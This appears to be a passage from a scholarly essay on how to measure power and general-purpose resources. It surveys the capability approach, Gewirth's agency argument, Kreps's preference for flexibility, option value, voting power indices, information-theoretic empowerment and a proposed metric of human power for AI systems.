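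But someone still has to decide which capabilities belong on the list. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Global Ethics* describes a dispute between universalists, including Nussbaum, and communitarians such as Michael Walzer. Communitarians deny that a single standard of human flourishing can be both detailed enough to be useful and general enough to fit very different ways of life. Nussbaum's entry on other species shows the difficulty. Many people have lived well without much interest in animals, and if "relations with other species" is vague enough to suit them, it gives a government little guidance. Sen asked in *Human Rights and Capabilities* whether his approach requires a full list, and he has generally preferred to leave the choice of capabilities to public discussion.

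Thomas Pogge, in *Can the Capability Approach Be Justified?*, defends a standard based on resources. He says the choice between this standard and the capability approach also depends on the rest of one's theory of justice. He worries that the capability approach would require people to compensate each other for every natural difference, even their type of hair, and that a theory which ranks people by what they can do will describe some of them as naturally inferior. He thinks a resource standard can instead require that institutions not be designed around the average person. On this view, Ana has a complaint because the town spent shared money on buses she can't board, and nobody has to say that anything is wrong with her legs.

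This seems to explain her complaint about the buses better. It accounts for 290 of the 390 a month by which she falls short of Ben. The other 100 is for the wheelchair, which she would need in any town, and it is less clear how a standard based only on resources would justify paying for it. Pogge's critics also argue that he relies on capabilities without admitting it, because finding out whether the buses favour people who can walk requires asking who is able to use them.

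### What every agent needs

Rawls derived his list from an idea of citizenship, and Nussbaum hers from an idea of a decent human life. The American philosopher Alan Gewirth tried to assume less, arguing in *Reason and Morality* (1978) that anyone who acts for any purpose must value freedom and well-being. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alan Gewirth (1912-2004)*, *freedom* here means controlling one's behaviour by one's own unforced choice, and *well-being* means the general conditions a person needs in order to act, and to maintain and expand her capacity to act successfully. These conditions include life, health, food and enough mental balance to turn wishes into behaviour.

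Gewirth's argument has these steps:

1. An agent who acts for a purpose regards that purpose as good, at least by her own standards.
2. She can't act for any purpose, or can't act with much chance of success, without freedom and well-being.
3. So she must regard her freedom and well-being as necessary goods.
4. So she must claim a right to them.
5. Her reason for claiming the right is that she is an agent with purposes, so she must accept that every other agent has the same right.

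Steps 1 to 3 concern what is useful whatever one wants. They are close to a claim of instrumental convergence, and they hold up fairly well. A monk who will vow obedience tomorrow needs his freedom today to make the vow. Even a saboteur who intends to die blowing up a bridge needs to stay alive until he reaches it. But he needs life and health only until the explosion, and savings for later would not help him. Gewirth's argument therefore gives each agent a reason to want a certain minimum for as long as she has something to do. It doesn't follow that she should want more and more, as Rawls supposes about income. Gewirth does include the means of *increasing* one's capacity to act, but these are less clearly necessary for someone whose plans are modest and already within her reach.

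Critics most often reject the step from 3 to 4. In *After Virtue* (1981), the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre objected that needing something is different from having a right to it, because a right presupposes rules that people have established and a need does not. Gewirth says that the rights at this stage are only prudential, meaning that the agent claims them because of her own needs as an agent and not on moral grounds. But suppose two climbers are trapped near a summit with one bottle of oxygen. Each needs it whatever she hopes to do with the rest of her life. Either can say, "I must have it, and you have no duty to leave it to me," without contradicting herself. She would then accept that the other needs the oxygen as much as she does, but not that either has a right to it.

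*Gewirthian Prudence, Generic Agency, and Moral Rights* (2024) raises a different question about the same step. A painter who has always known what she wants might prefer a right to canvas and good light over a right to goods that agents in general need. The article argues that prudence, in Gewirth's sense, requires her to identify with the role of a generic agent. She has to reason as though she didn't know she was a painter, much like someone behind Rawls's veil of ignorance.

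Step 5 is also disputed. *Reason and Morality: A Critique of Alan Gewirth's Argument for an Egalitarian Morality* argues that Gewirth has not shown agency to be the only possible ground for the claim. Someone who based her right on unusual intelligence, for example, would have to extend it only to people as intelligent as herself. This objection challenges the egalitarian conclusion, but even someone who thinks only intelligent people have rights needs freedom and health to get anything done.

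## Decision theory: the value of options before one knows what one will want

Gewirth looked for things that every agent needs. Someone deciding what to keep for her own future has a narrower problem, because she only has to allow for what she herself might come to want. The young woman who might turn out to want medicine, a farm or the monastery could put a figure on the value of her savings only because the example supplied a probability for each plan and a number for how well it would go. Most people couldn't supply those numbers, but their choices show that they care about keeping options open, as when they pay extra for a ticket they can change. The American economist David Kreps worked out what such choices imply about a person's view of her own future wants.

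### Choosing a menu

Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, studied two-stage choices. A person first chooses a *menu*, a set of items, and later picks one item from it. If she already knew what she would want, she would value each menu by its best item and ignore the rest. Kreps wanted to allow for someone who would rather have two menus combined than either alone.

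He assumed that she can rank all the menus made from a finite number of items, and that her ranking meets two conditions:

- Adding items never makes a menu worse.
- If adding certain items to a menu makes it no better, then adding them still makes it no better once the menu has grown in other ways.

The second condition holds because an item adds nothing to a menu only if she would never prefer it to everything else there. If salad adds nothing to a menu of pasta and curry, she would never want salad more than both pasta and curry. Salad therefore adds nothing to a menu of pasta, curry and soup either.

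Kreps proved that a person whose ranking meets these conditions acts as if she had a list of possible future tastes and valued each menu A by the formula

V(A) = Σₛ max u(x, s), with x chosen from A

Here s is a possible taste, and u(x, s) is how good item x is under that taste. For each taste, she finds the value of the best item on the menu, and then she adds up these values. The probability of each taste doesn't appear separately because it is already included in u.

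Suppose Joan has to book a restaurant in the morning. One restaurant serves pasta and salad, and the other serves pasta, salad and curry. By the evening she will want either mild or spicy food, and she thinks there is a 25% chance that she will want spicy food. The table shows what each dish would be worth to her in pounds.

| | If she wants mild food (75%) | If she wants spicy food (25%) | Average |
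|---|---|---|---|
| **Pasta** | 20 | 8 | 17 |
| **Salad** | 14 | 10 | 13 |
| **Curry** | 4 | 22 | 8.50 |

At the smaller restaurant she would have pasta on a mild evening and salad on a spicy one, so its menu is worth

0.75 × 20 + 0.25 × 10 = £17.50

At the larger restaurant she would have curry on a spicy evening, so its menu is worth

0.75 × 20 + 0.25 × 22 = £20.50

If the food costs the same at both, she should pay up to £3 extra to eat at the larger one. More generally, if p is the chance that she will want spicy food, the larger menu is worth £12 × p more. A £2 table charge is therefore worth paying only if p is above one in six.

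Curry is the worst of the three dishes on average. If both restaurants required her to order in the morning, she would order pasta at either, and the larger menu would be worth no more than the smaller one. An option that is poor on average can be well worth keeping, but only for someone who will know more about what she wants by the time she has to choose.

An observer cannot work backwards from Joan's bookings to the tastes she expects to have. She would make exactly the same bookings if she thought the two kinds of evening equally likely, but cared one and a half times as much as she does now about what she ate on the mild ones and half as much on the spicy ones. Sadowski (2009), in *Conditional Preference for Flexibility*, criticises earlier models in general because they cannot separate how strong a taste is from how likely the person thinks it is. His own model lets the choice of menu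 depend on information as well, as if Joan could book after hearing a weather forecast.

In Kreps's model, different lists of tastes can fit the same choices. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2001), in *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space*, removed this ambiguity by allowing menus to contain lotteries, such as a dish that the kitchen picks by tossing a coin. They showed that the list is then essentially unique. A person's choices among menus can therefore reveal which tastes she allows for, but not how much of an option's value comes from the chance that she will want it and how much from how strongly she would want it.

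### Waiting to find out

At the larger restaurant, ordering in the evening instead of the morning is worth £3.50 to Joan, the difference between £20.50 and the £17 she would expect from ordering pasta in advance. In 1967 the British statistician I. J. Good proved a general result of this kind. If information is free, the expected utility of deciding after learning it is never lower than that of deciding now. In symbols,

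Σₖ P(eₖ) max EU(a | eₖ) ≥ max Σₖ P(eₖ) EU(a | eₖ)

where a is an act, eₖ is one of the things she might learn, and EU(a | eₖ) is the expected utility of the act once she has learned it. On the left she learns first and then picks the best act for what she has learned. On the right she has to pick one act for every case. She can't expect to lose by learning, because whatever she learns, she can still do what she would have done without it. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, traces the argument back to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a neglected article that Hosiasson published in 1931.

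The theorem requires that the information be free, that the person revise her probabilities by the standard rule when she learns something, and that she choose the act with the highest expected utility. Good also assumed that she becomes certain of what she learns. *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* (Graves, 1989) extended the result to evidence that only makes something more probable, such as a glimpse of a face in bad light.

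Good's theorem also requires that learning not change the acts themselves or how well they turn out, a condition that is easier to overlook. Suppose a woman can take a free genetic test before buying life insurance, and the insurer is entitled to ask for the result. The test may raise the price of her policy, so she may reasonably buy the policy first. *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* calls Good's conclusion clearly false when stated without such restrictions. With them, the theorem supports Kreps's picture, since Joan's menu stays the same while she finds out what she wants.

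In many real decisions, acting now removes some of the options. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, studied decisions such as whether to develop wild land and introduced what economists call *quasi-option value*. The OECD defines it as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible decision. It arises only if there is uncertainty, the decision is irreversible, and there will be a chance to learn more.

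Suppose a town could build on a marsh, and that building would bring benefits of 10 in each of the next two decades. Left alone, the marsh is worth 8 in the first decade. In the second it will be worth either 16 or 2, with equal probability, depending on how much the residents come to care about it.

| | First decade | Second decade | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Build now** | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| **Wait, but learn nothing** | 8 | 10 | 18 |
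| **Wait and learn** | 8 | 13 | 21 |

If the town learns nothing by waiting, it will build in the second decade, because the marsh is worth only 9 on average. If it does learn, it will keep the marsh when it is worth 16 and build when it is worth 2, for an average of 13. The town therefore has a good reason to wait only if it will learn by waiting. Even then, if it could cheaply turn buildings back into marsh, it should build now and restore the marsh later if people wanted it.

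The quasi-option value here is 3, the difference between the last two rows. The gain from waiting is only 1, because the town also loses 2 in the first decade by waiting. Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, explains that quasi-option value is the value of learning given that one preserves, whereas the Dixit-Pindyck option value, which economists use for investments, is the net value of preserving given that one will learn. Someone who mistakes quasi-option value for this net value will wait too often. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, adds that some of the standard conclusions need changing if the town can build on part of the marsh.

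Waiting can also be irreversible. A child who puts off learning the violin until she knows whether she wants to be a violinist will probably never become a very good one. General advice to keep one's options open doesn't help her much, because practising and not practising each close some options.

### When an extra option does harm

Kreps's first condition, that adding items never makes a menu worse, is false of anyone who has asked a friend to hide the biscuits. Gul and Pesendorfer (2001), in *Temptation and Self-Control*, describe a woman who wants a vegetarian lunch when she thinks about it in the morning but will crave a hamburger by lunchtime. They value a menu by

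U(A) = max [u(x) + v(x)] − max v(y), with x and y both chosen from A

Here u is how much she values a dish when nothing tempts her, and v is how strongly the dish tempts her. She picks the dish with the highest u + v. The cost of self-control is the v of the most tempting dish on the menu minus the v of the dish she picks.

Suppose the vegetarian dish has a u of 10 and a v of 0, and the hamburger has a u of 4 and a v of 3. If the restaurant serves only the vegetarian dish, the menu is worth 10. If it serves both, she picks the vegetarian dish, because its u and v add up to 10 and the hamburger's add up to 7, but resisting the hamburger lowers the menu's value by 3, to 7. So she has a reason to choose a vegetarian restaurant even though she would have resisted the hamburger. If the hamburger had a v of 8, she would give in, and the menu with both dishes would be worth 4, the same as a menu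 with only the hamburger.

Earlier work, beginning with the economist Robert Strotz in 1955, treated such a person as someone whose preferences change between morning and lunchtime. Strotz's account and Gul and Pesendorfer's predict the same behaviour when the temptation is overwhelming, but they disagree about whether she gains by removing the hamburger from her options. On Strotz's account, her morning self gets its way at the expense of her lunchtime self, which looks more like power-over than self-control. Gul and Pesendorfer hold her preferences fixed, so she is better off without the temptation.

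Their model can't represent Joan's preference. They assume that a combination of two menus is never better than the better one or worse than the worse one, a condition they call *Set Betweenness*, but Joan prefers a menu with both pasta and curry to a menu with only one of them because she doesn't know which she will fancy. Gul and Pesendorfer acknowledge that their condition also excludes temptations that add up or that strike at random. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini dispute the condition in *Temptation-Driven Preferences* (2009), and their 2001 model had already allowed a person to welcome flexibility in some circumstances and prefer commitment in others. That seems more realistic, since many people want a curry available in case they feel like one but would rather not walk past the cakes.

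Giving up an option can also change what somebody else does. In *An Essay on Bargaining*, the American economist Thomas Schelling (1956) imagines a buyer for whom a house is worth $20,000. The seller knows this and holds out for a high price, though he would accept $16,000 rather than lose the sale. So the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000 for the house. Buying it at $17,000 would now cost him $22,000 in all, so he would rather walk away. Once the seller sees this, he has to take $16,000 or keep the house. The buyer has gained power-over the seller by giving up some of his own power-to.

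This works only if the buyer can't get out of the bet and the seller knows about it. The seller might pay the third party a small sum to release the buyer, unless that person is hard to reach. The seller might also commit himself to $19,000 first. If both post binding letters on the same day, there will be no sale, although each would have preferred one.

Schelling concludes that money, strength and intelligence are "by no means universal advantages" in bargaining. A government too weak to collect taxes, for example, may receive foreign aid that it wouldn't get if it could collect them. This is a real but narrow exception to the idea that such resources help with every goal. The same government needs taxes to pay for schools and police, so it would be foolish to stay weak for the sake of the aid.

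The philosopher Gerald Dworkin extended the point beyond bargaining in his article "Is More Choice Better than Less?", and *Against the Right to Die* sets out his argument. A shop's night cashier is better off if he can't open the safe. If he could, robbers would come, because he and they both know he would be right to open it with a gun to his head. The ability would therefore put him in danger even if he never used it wrongly.

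Options also make people responsible for things that used to just happen. Someone invited to dinner can no longer be absent without having refused. *Against the Right to Die* applies this to euthanasia. Even if patients never chose wrongly, a patient with a recognised right to die might have to justify staying alive to relatives who bear the cost of his care, which nobody would have asked of him before. The essay compares this to a right to duel, which would give people in a society obsessed with honour a reason to duel that they don't have when duelling is impossible. The argument shows that an option can harm people who use it wisely, but not how many patients would be harmed this way, or that their loss would outweigh the benefit to those who want the option.

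A defender of the general usefulness of power can reply that the woman who can choose a vegetarian restaurant has more options in the morning than a woman who can't, and that the house buyer needed to be able to make a bet. On this view, both gained from an additional power to bind themselves. This reply works well for temptation, and it works for bargaining as long as the other side doesn't bind itself too.

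It fails for Dworkin's cases. As *Against the Right to Die* points out, asking someone whether she would like an invitation usually puts her in the same awkward position as inviting her. A cashier who could get the combination by telephoning the manager would attract robbers just as well as one who knew it by heart. But a combination that nobody suspected him of having would do him no harm. Apart from temptation, the harm in all these cases comes from what other people expect, demand or believe. A castaway with steady tastes could therefore collect every tool he found without risking any of these harms.

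### Experiences that change what one wants

Joan may not know whether she will want pasta or curry, but she has eaten both. The American philosopher L. A. Paul argued in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that some of the most important choices in life are different. She calls an experience *transformative* if it teaches a person something she could not have learned in any other way, as tasting a new kind of fruit does, and also changes what she cares about most. Paul's main example is having a first child. On her view, a childless woman can't know what being a parent would be like for her, and she can't simply rely on what matters to her now, since having the child may change that.

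If Paul is right, the woman can't fill in the numbers u(x, s) in Kreps's formula by imagining herself with each possible taste. But she could instead ask parents who used to be like her, or look up how satisfied such people are. Paul replies that she may learn from such evidence how people generally fare, but that if she decides on that basis alone, she is no longer choosing by her own understanding of what her life would be like. This is a serious objection to deciding that way, but it doesn't show that the numbers can't be estimated. Estimating the value of general-purpose means is easier still, because she can expect to need her health and some money whether or not she has a child, without knowing what either life would feel like.

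In 1992 Kreps reinterpreted his model to cover contingencies that a person can't foresee, and Dekel and colleagues built on that reading. Someone might keep a spare room and some money in the bank because "something may come up", without being able to say what. If her choices among menus are orderly enough, she acts as if she had coherent beliefs about her future preferences, though she may not actually hold such beliefs. The model describes how much she values flexibility today. It doesn't show that she will later think the flexibility was worth what she gave up for it.

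A transformative choice causes a further problem, because Kreps's formula uses the same tastes and the same weights for every menu. Suppose the young woman thinks there is a 20% chance that she will come to want a monastic life if she stays away from the monastery, and a 70% chance if she spends a year there. If she values the year using the 70%, she counts in its favor a want that the year would produce. The same reasoning would also give her a reason to do something that made her content with very little, like the prisoner who stopped wanting to see his daughter. If she uses the 20%, she ignores what she will probably want if she goes. Kreps's theorem offers no way to choose between the two figures.

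Paul suggests that a person should ask whether she wants to discover what the new life would be like and who she would become. This gives her a reason to act on now, because she is already curious about the new life, but it doesn't help her decide how much to save in the meantime.

A woman who is unsure about having children might prefer to put off the decision and keep both options open. Waiting has quasi-option value if she may learn something useful in the meantime, such as whether her partner is reliable or whether she can afford to work less. But if Paul is right, she will learn what being a parent is like for her only by becoming one, and she can't undo that. So waiting won't give her the information she most needs, and after a certain age she will no longer be able to have children.

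Monasteries deal with the problem more directly, usually by having a newcomer live as a novice before she takes permanent vows. She can leave if the life doesn't suit her. She would learn something about the food and the early mornings in a month, and much more in a year or two. But by then the life may also have changed what she wants, in which case she would be comparing medicine and farming with the monastery by the tastes of a novice.

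## Measures of power that leave goals out

A measure of power that did not depend on tastes would avoid the novice's difficulty. It would also suit those who have to compare people's power without knowing their aims, such as the drafters of a constitution. Political scientists, economists and computer scientists have all tried to construct such a measure.

### A vote that never matters

Barry's measure of power leaves open how much each possible pattern of other people's preferences should count. The oldest index of voting power counts every pattern of votes equally. The British scientist Lionel Penrose proposed it in 1946. According to *Voting in the European Union*, his work went unnoticed until the American lawyer John Banzhaf arrived at the same method independently in 1965. On a council of n members, a member's index is

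β = d / 2ⁿ⁻¹

Here d is the number of combinations of yes and no votes by the other members in which her vote decides the result. The index is therefore the probability that her vote decides the result if everyone else votes by tossing a coin.

In 1958 the Council of the European Economic Community had six members with 17 votes between them, and a proposal needed 12 votes to pass by weighted majority. For any one member, the other five could vote in 32 ways.

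| Member | Votes | Decisive if the others cast | Patterns out of 32 | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **France, West Germany, Italy** (each) | 4 | 8 to 11 votes in favour | 10 | 0.31 |
| **Belgium, Netherlands** (each) | 2 | 10 or 11 in favour | 6 | 0.19 |
| **Luxembourg** | 1 | exactly 11 in favour | 0 | 0 |

The other five held 4 or 2 votes each, so their total was always even and could never be 11. Luxembourg had about 6% of the votes but no power, except on matters that required unanimity, where it had a veto like every other member.

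The other members' figures depend on the assumption that everyone votes independently. If France and West Germany always voted the same way, Italy would be decisive with probability 0.38 instead of 0.31, and Belgium with probability 0.13 instead of 0.19, under the same rules. *The Mathematics and Statistics of Voting Power* (Gelman, Katz and Tuerlinckx, 2002) says that such indexes "ultimately depend on statistical models of voting".

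Gelman, Katz and Bafumi (2004), in *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work*, tested the coin-tossing model against real elections. If citizens voted by tossing coins, the winner's percentage margin would be inversely proportional to the square root of the number of voters, so a state with a hundred times as many voters as another would have margins a tenth as wide. But in US presidential elections from 1960 to 2000, state margins were roughly proportional to the number of voters raised to the power −0.16, rather than the −0.5 that coin-tossing predicts. With an exponent of −0.16, the larger state's margins would be about half as wide. The fitted exponent was also closer to 0 than to −0.5 in elections to Congress and state legislatures, and in European national elections.

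The likely reason is that a recession or a scandal shifts opinion across a whole region or country, so voters move together. When Gelman and colleagues removed the national swings from the presidential results and assigned congressional districts to states at random, the fitted exponent was −0.494.

This matters for how many votes a country should have. Penrose concluded that a nation of 400 million people should have ten times as many votes in an international assembly as a nation of 4 million. Gelman and colleagues conclude that weights proportional to population are basically fair to individual citizens, which would give the larger nation a hundred times as many votes. Their finding doesn't change Luxembourg's score of zero, because no pattern of votes, however likely, would have made its vote decisive.

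Defenders of the index reply that it measures what a constitution gives its members and does not predict how they will vote. The economist Dennis Leech, whom Gelman and colleagues quote, argues that each voter has the right to vote either way, so the index should count every possible pattern of votes. This is a good reason not to adjust France's weight just because it happens to agree with West Germany this year. It is a weaker reason for counting all the patterns equally, because the voters' rights determine which patterns are possible but not how much each should count. Gelman and colleagues point out that a model can treat all voters the same and still let neighbours vote alike. Such models support the square-root rule, proportional weights or anything in between.

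The index may do better where people have no lasting allegiances. *Standard Voting Power Indices Work* describes an experiment in which people who controlled blocks of votes bargained in supervised chat rooms, under conditions designed to remove most political forces other than vote trading. Two standard indices reflected the power of the blocks, while other indices and simple proportions did not. This supports the defenders' view that an index can measure the power that voting rules alone give. It doesn't show that the indices work for electorates whose members are influenced by the same news.

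### Counting options

A proposal either passes or fails, but most choices have more than two possible results. The simplest measure of what someone can choose is a count of her options. The economists Prasanta Pattanaik and Yongsheng Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, showed that anyone who accepts three conditions has to rank menus this way:

- Any two menus with a single item offer the same freedom, since neither offers a choice.
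- A menu of two different items offers more freedom than a menu with only one of them.
- If an item is on neither of two menus, adding it to both doesn't change which of them offers more freedom.

By the first condition, a menu of only curry ties with a menu of only salad. By the third, they still tie when a cook adds pasta to both. Repeating the step shows that any two menus of the same length tie, and the second condition then puts longer menus above shorter ones. So menu A offers at least as much freedom as menu B if and only if

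|A| ≥ |B|

where |A| is the number of items on A. Joan's larger restaurant, with three dishes, therefore offers more freedom than the smaller one, with two. But so would a restaurant that served penne, fusilli and macaroni in the same sauce.

The third condition causes this problem. Adding penne creates a real choice on a menu of curry but hardly any on a menu of fusilli. Sen also objected that someone choosing among three terrible options has less freedom than someone choosing among three excellent ones.

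The first condition is easier to defend when there is only one item. In Barry's terms, a person who will get an excellent dinner whatever she does is lucky, not powerful. The third condition is harder to defend because it extends the tie to longer menus, where a choice among good things seems worth more than a choice among bad ones. In *On Preference and Freedom* (1998), Pattanaik and Xu proposed considering the preferences that a reasonable person might have. That would deal with the terrible options, but someone would first have to decide what a reasonable person might want.

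### Influence in bits

A count of options also ignores whether they work. In 2005 the computer scientists Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed a measure based on results, which they called *empowerment*. Unlike Pratto's concept of the same name, it doesn't involve anyone's goals. It is the largest amount of information that an agent's actions can carry about what happens next:

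E = max [H(S) − H(S | A)]

Here A is the action and S is the later state of the world. H(S) is the uncertainty about that state, in bits, and H(S | A) is the uncertainty that remains once one knows the action. The maximum is over all probability distributions on the available actions. These distributions are used only in the calculation, and the agent does not have to choose its actions according to any of them.

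Suppose a lift has two buttons for two floors. If both buttons always work, the passenger's empowerment is 1 bit. If each button sends her to the wrong floor one time in ten, her empowerment falls to 0.53 bits, and if the lift goes to a random floor whichever button she presses, it is 0. A third button that duplicates one of the others adds nothing. When chance plays no part, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different results she can produce.

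The main objection is that these results may not matter to anyone. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, describe a person who has three moves and might have any one of four goals. Her machine has two settings:

- In the first, she controls seven switches that affect none of the four goals. At each move she can flip one switch or leave them all alone, so she can produce 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 different sequences, and her empowerment is 9 bits.
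- In the second, the switches are dead but she can carry out any of the four goals. She can do so at her first, second or third move, or not at all, which makes 13 sequences and about 3.7 bits.

Empowerment is therefore higher in the setting where she can't achieve anything she might want. An AI model drafted the paper and worked out its derivations, as its human authors acknowledge, but a reader can check this case by hand.

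A defender of empowerment could leave the seven switches out of the description of the world. That would give the right answer, but only because somebody had decided the switches don't matter.

Empowerment also doesn't depend on what the agent knows. If someone wires each lift button to the opposite floor, the passenger's empowerment is still 1 bit. She can get where she wants if she knows about the wiring, but if she trusts the labels, she will always arrive at the wrong floor.

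### Counting attainable goals

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, wanted a measure of people's power that an AI system could use without finding out what any particular person wants. A second paper, Heitzig and Potham (2026), *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, derives the measure for a single person from a set of axioms. The formula is

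I = log₂ Σ C(g)^ζ, with ζ greater than 1

The sum is over every goal g the person might have. C(g) is the probability that she would attain g if she pursued it, reduced somewhat for delay. Like Sen's capabilities, C(g) concerns what she could achieve, whether or not she wants to. If she can attain k goals for certain and no others, her score is log₂ k, so for people who face no uncertainty, the score gives the same ranking as counting attainable goals.

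The formula differs from empowerment when chance is involved. Suppose Joan can choose between two certain outcomes, a red card and a blue card. In another game she chooses whether to toss a red coin or a blue one, so there are four possible results: red heads, red tails, blue heads and blue tails. Ignore delay, and count only the final results as possible goals. With an exponent of 2, her scores are

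- two certain outcomes: log₂ (1² + 1²) = 1 bit
- two coin tosses: log₂ (4 × (½)²) = log₂ 1 = 0 bits

Her empowerment is 1 bit in both games. With the cards, she can create 1 bit of uncertainty about the result, and knowing her choice removes all of it. With the coins, there are 2 bits of uncertainty, and knowing her choice removes 1 bit, because the colour always shows which coin she chose. Empowerment doesn't depend on whether she got the face she wanted.

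The score for the coins is 2 − ζ bits. An exponent ζ of 1 would give 1 bit, the same as empowerment, while 1.5 would give half a bit and 3 would give −1 bit.

### Which axioms do the work?

The axioms for a single person's power lead to the formula in stages.

| Conditions | What they force |
|---|---|
| Only the probabilities of attaining goals matter, not which goals they belong to. Raising any of them raises power. A goal that is equally attainable in two situations doesn't affect which ranks higher, and an unreachable goal adds nothing. | Power depends on a sum, with one term for each goal |
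| Moving probability from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one raises power. | Each term rises faster than the probability does |
| Delaying everything equally doesn't change which situation ranks higher. | Each term is the probability raised to a fixed power above 1 |
| Power over two independent situations is the sum of the power over each. | The total is a logarithm |

The condition in the second row, which Heitzig and Potham call *reliability preference*, separates their metric from empowerment. Each result of the coin tosses has a probability of ½. If Joan could move all the probability of red tails to red heads, and all that of blue tails to blue heads, she would be choosing between two certain outcomes, and the condition implies that she would have more power. Heitzig and Potham use the comparison between certain outcomes and coin tosses to illustrate the condition, so the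 formula's agreement with it isn't independent evidence for either.

The condition is also open to question. Suppose Joan is equally likely to want each of the four results. With the coins, she has an even chance of getting what she wants. If she could instead choose red heads or blue heads for certain, but could never get tails, she would still have an even chance, because she is as likely to want tails as heads. The method used to value the young woman's savings averages over possible goals, so it would rank the two situations equally. An exponent above 1 ranks the second situation higher, because it favours serving some goals reliably over giving every goal a chance. But if Joan turned out to want tails, she would rather have had the coins.

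Heitzig and Potham explained in 2025 that they chose an exponent above 1 so that an AI system using the metric would try to reduce uncertainty. That may be a good design choice, but it doesn't show that Joan has less power with the coins.

They argue for an exponent of exactly 2 mainly by appealing to symmetry. If a person can choose any of four outcomes for certain, her score is 2 bits. If the same outcome occurs whatever she does, her score is 0. If each of the four occurs with probability ¼ whatever she does, an exponent of 2 makes her score −2. They suggest thinking of the first case as one where she has all the power and the last as one where nature has it. The axioms don't require these two scores to be equal and opposite, and an exponent of 1.5 also satisfies the axioms.

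The metric also accounts for mistakes, because C(g) depends on how the person would actually behave. Suppose someone is twenty times as likely to pick the option she wants as any other single option. If each option serves a different goal and the exponent is 2, her scores are as follows.

| Number of options | Empowerment | Heitzig and Potham's metric |
|---|---|---|
| **5** | 2.3 bits | 1.8 bits |
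| **19** | 4.2 bits | 2.4 bits |
| **100** | 6.6 bits | 1.5 bits |

Her score is highest at 19 options, because beyond that the extra mistakes outweigh the extra goals. This seems an improvement on empowerment and on a plain count of options, both of which always give a longer menu a higher score.

### What researchers have tested

In their 2025 paper, Heitzig and Potham tested whether a machine can learn to raise the score. They put a robot and a simulated human in a small grid where a locked door blocked the human's way. The robot didn't know which square the human wanted to reach, so it treated every open square as a possible goal. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way. But opening the door would also raise the human's empowerment, so the result doesn't show that the score is a better measure than empowerment.

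Ruiz-Serra and colleagues compared the measures in 50,000 randomly generated choices, each with eight actions and five outcomes. Every outcome was a possible goal, so there was nothing like the seven useless switches. Even so, the rankings by empowerment and by Heitzig and Potham's metric had an average correlation of only 0.58, where 1 would mean identical rankings. These simulations used an exponent of 1, which the axioms exclude.

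Neither study involved real people, so neither shows that people with higher scores are better able to get what they want. Heitzig and Potham call for tests with human subjects.

### Which results count as different?

In the coin game, Joan's scores also depend on how finely someone divides up the results.

| Joan's choice | Results that count as different | Empowerment | Heitzig and Potham's metric, exponent 2 |
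|---|---|---|---|
| **Two certain outcomes** | both cards | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| **Two coin tosses** | colour and face | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| **Two coin tosses** | colour only | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| **Two coin tosses** | face only | 0 bits | −1 bit |

Joan can do the same things with the coins in each of the last three rows. She has full control over the result if only the colour matters and none if only the face matters.

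Heitzig and Potham note that some goals come in many more variations than others, and that a badly chosen list of goals could distort the metric or let someone manipulate it. One remedy they consider is to make every possible state of the world a goal. But whoever builds the model of the world would then decide how finely to divide its states, just as someone has to decide whether penne and fusilli are one option or two.

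The weights are also a choice, even when they are equal. Pattanaik and Xu give each option the same weight, and Heitzig and Potham do the same for each goal. The voting index distinguishes only two results, but it gives every pattern of votes the same weight. Equal weights favour whoever has many options of the kind that the list divides most finely.

All these decisions require a view about which differences people might care about, though not knowledge of what any particular person wants. Some comparisons don't depend on these decisions. Luxembourg had no power in a weighted vote, however likely each pattern of votes was. Similarly, if one person has all of another's options and more, and neither makes mistakes, none of these measures will rank the first person lower. But when each can do something the other can't, as with Ana and Ben, the ranking can change with the list of outcomes and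 the weights.

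## Historical and field studies: how money, relationships and reputation serve many ends

Ranking Ana and Ben would be much easier if people could freely exchange one source of power for another. If Ana could buy friends at a fixed price and Ben could sell his, it would hardly matter which of them started with savings and which with connections, and one could add up what each had in pounds. So the fungibility of money, relationships and reputation affects both how many ends they serve and whether anyone can compare two people's holdings. (Personal conversion factors, such as Ana's need for a wheelchair, are a different matter, since they concern what a person can do with goods she already has.)

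### Is power like money?

The American sociologist Talcott Parsons thought that power and money work in much the same way. In *On the Concept of Political Power* (1963), he pointed out that money is useless in itself, and that people accept it because they expect others to accept it from them. Similarly, a tax inspector doesn't have to persuade or bribe each shopkeeper, because shopkeepers accept that her demands are binding and expect one another to comply. Force backs her demands as gold once backed banknotes, but a government would soon run out of force if it had to use it every time.

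This comparison helps explain how people can hand over power before anyone knows what it will be for. Voters give a government authority to make decisions that nobody has foreseen, much as depositors leave money in a bank without saying how the bank should use it. A bank lends out more than it keeps in its vault, and on Parsons's account a trusted government can likewise make more commitments than it could enforce all at once. Both are in trouble if everyone loses confidence at the same time. On this view, the total amount of power can grow, so one group's gain need not be another's loss. The British sociologist Anthony Giddens objected in 1968 that Parsons had overlooked the people subject to leaders' power, who may not share the leaders' goals.

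Parsons's comparison of power to money also makes power look more general than it is. A shopkeeper will accept a tax inspector's banknote for anything he sells, but he will obey her orders only about tax. Parsons explains why her authority depends on trust, but it would depend on trust even if it served only one purpose.

### What an exchange costs

The French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu, in *Forms of Capital*, distinguished three kinds of capital. *Economic capital* is money and property. *Cultural capital* includes knowledge, manners, works of art and educational qualifications. *Social capital* consists of the connections and memberships a person can call on. He thought people can turn any of these into the others, but that most of the exchanges take time and some fail.

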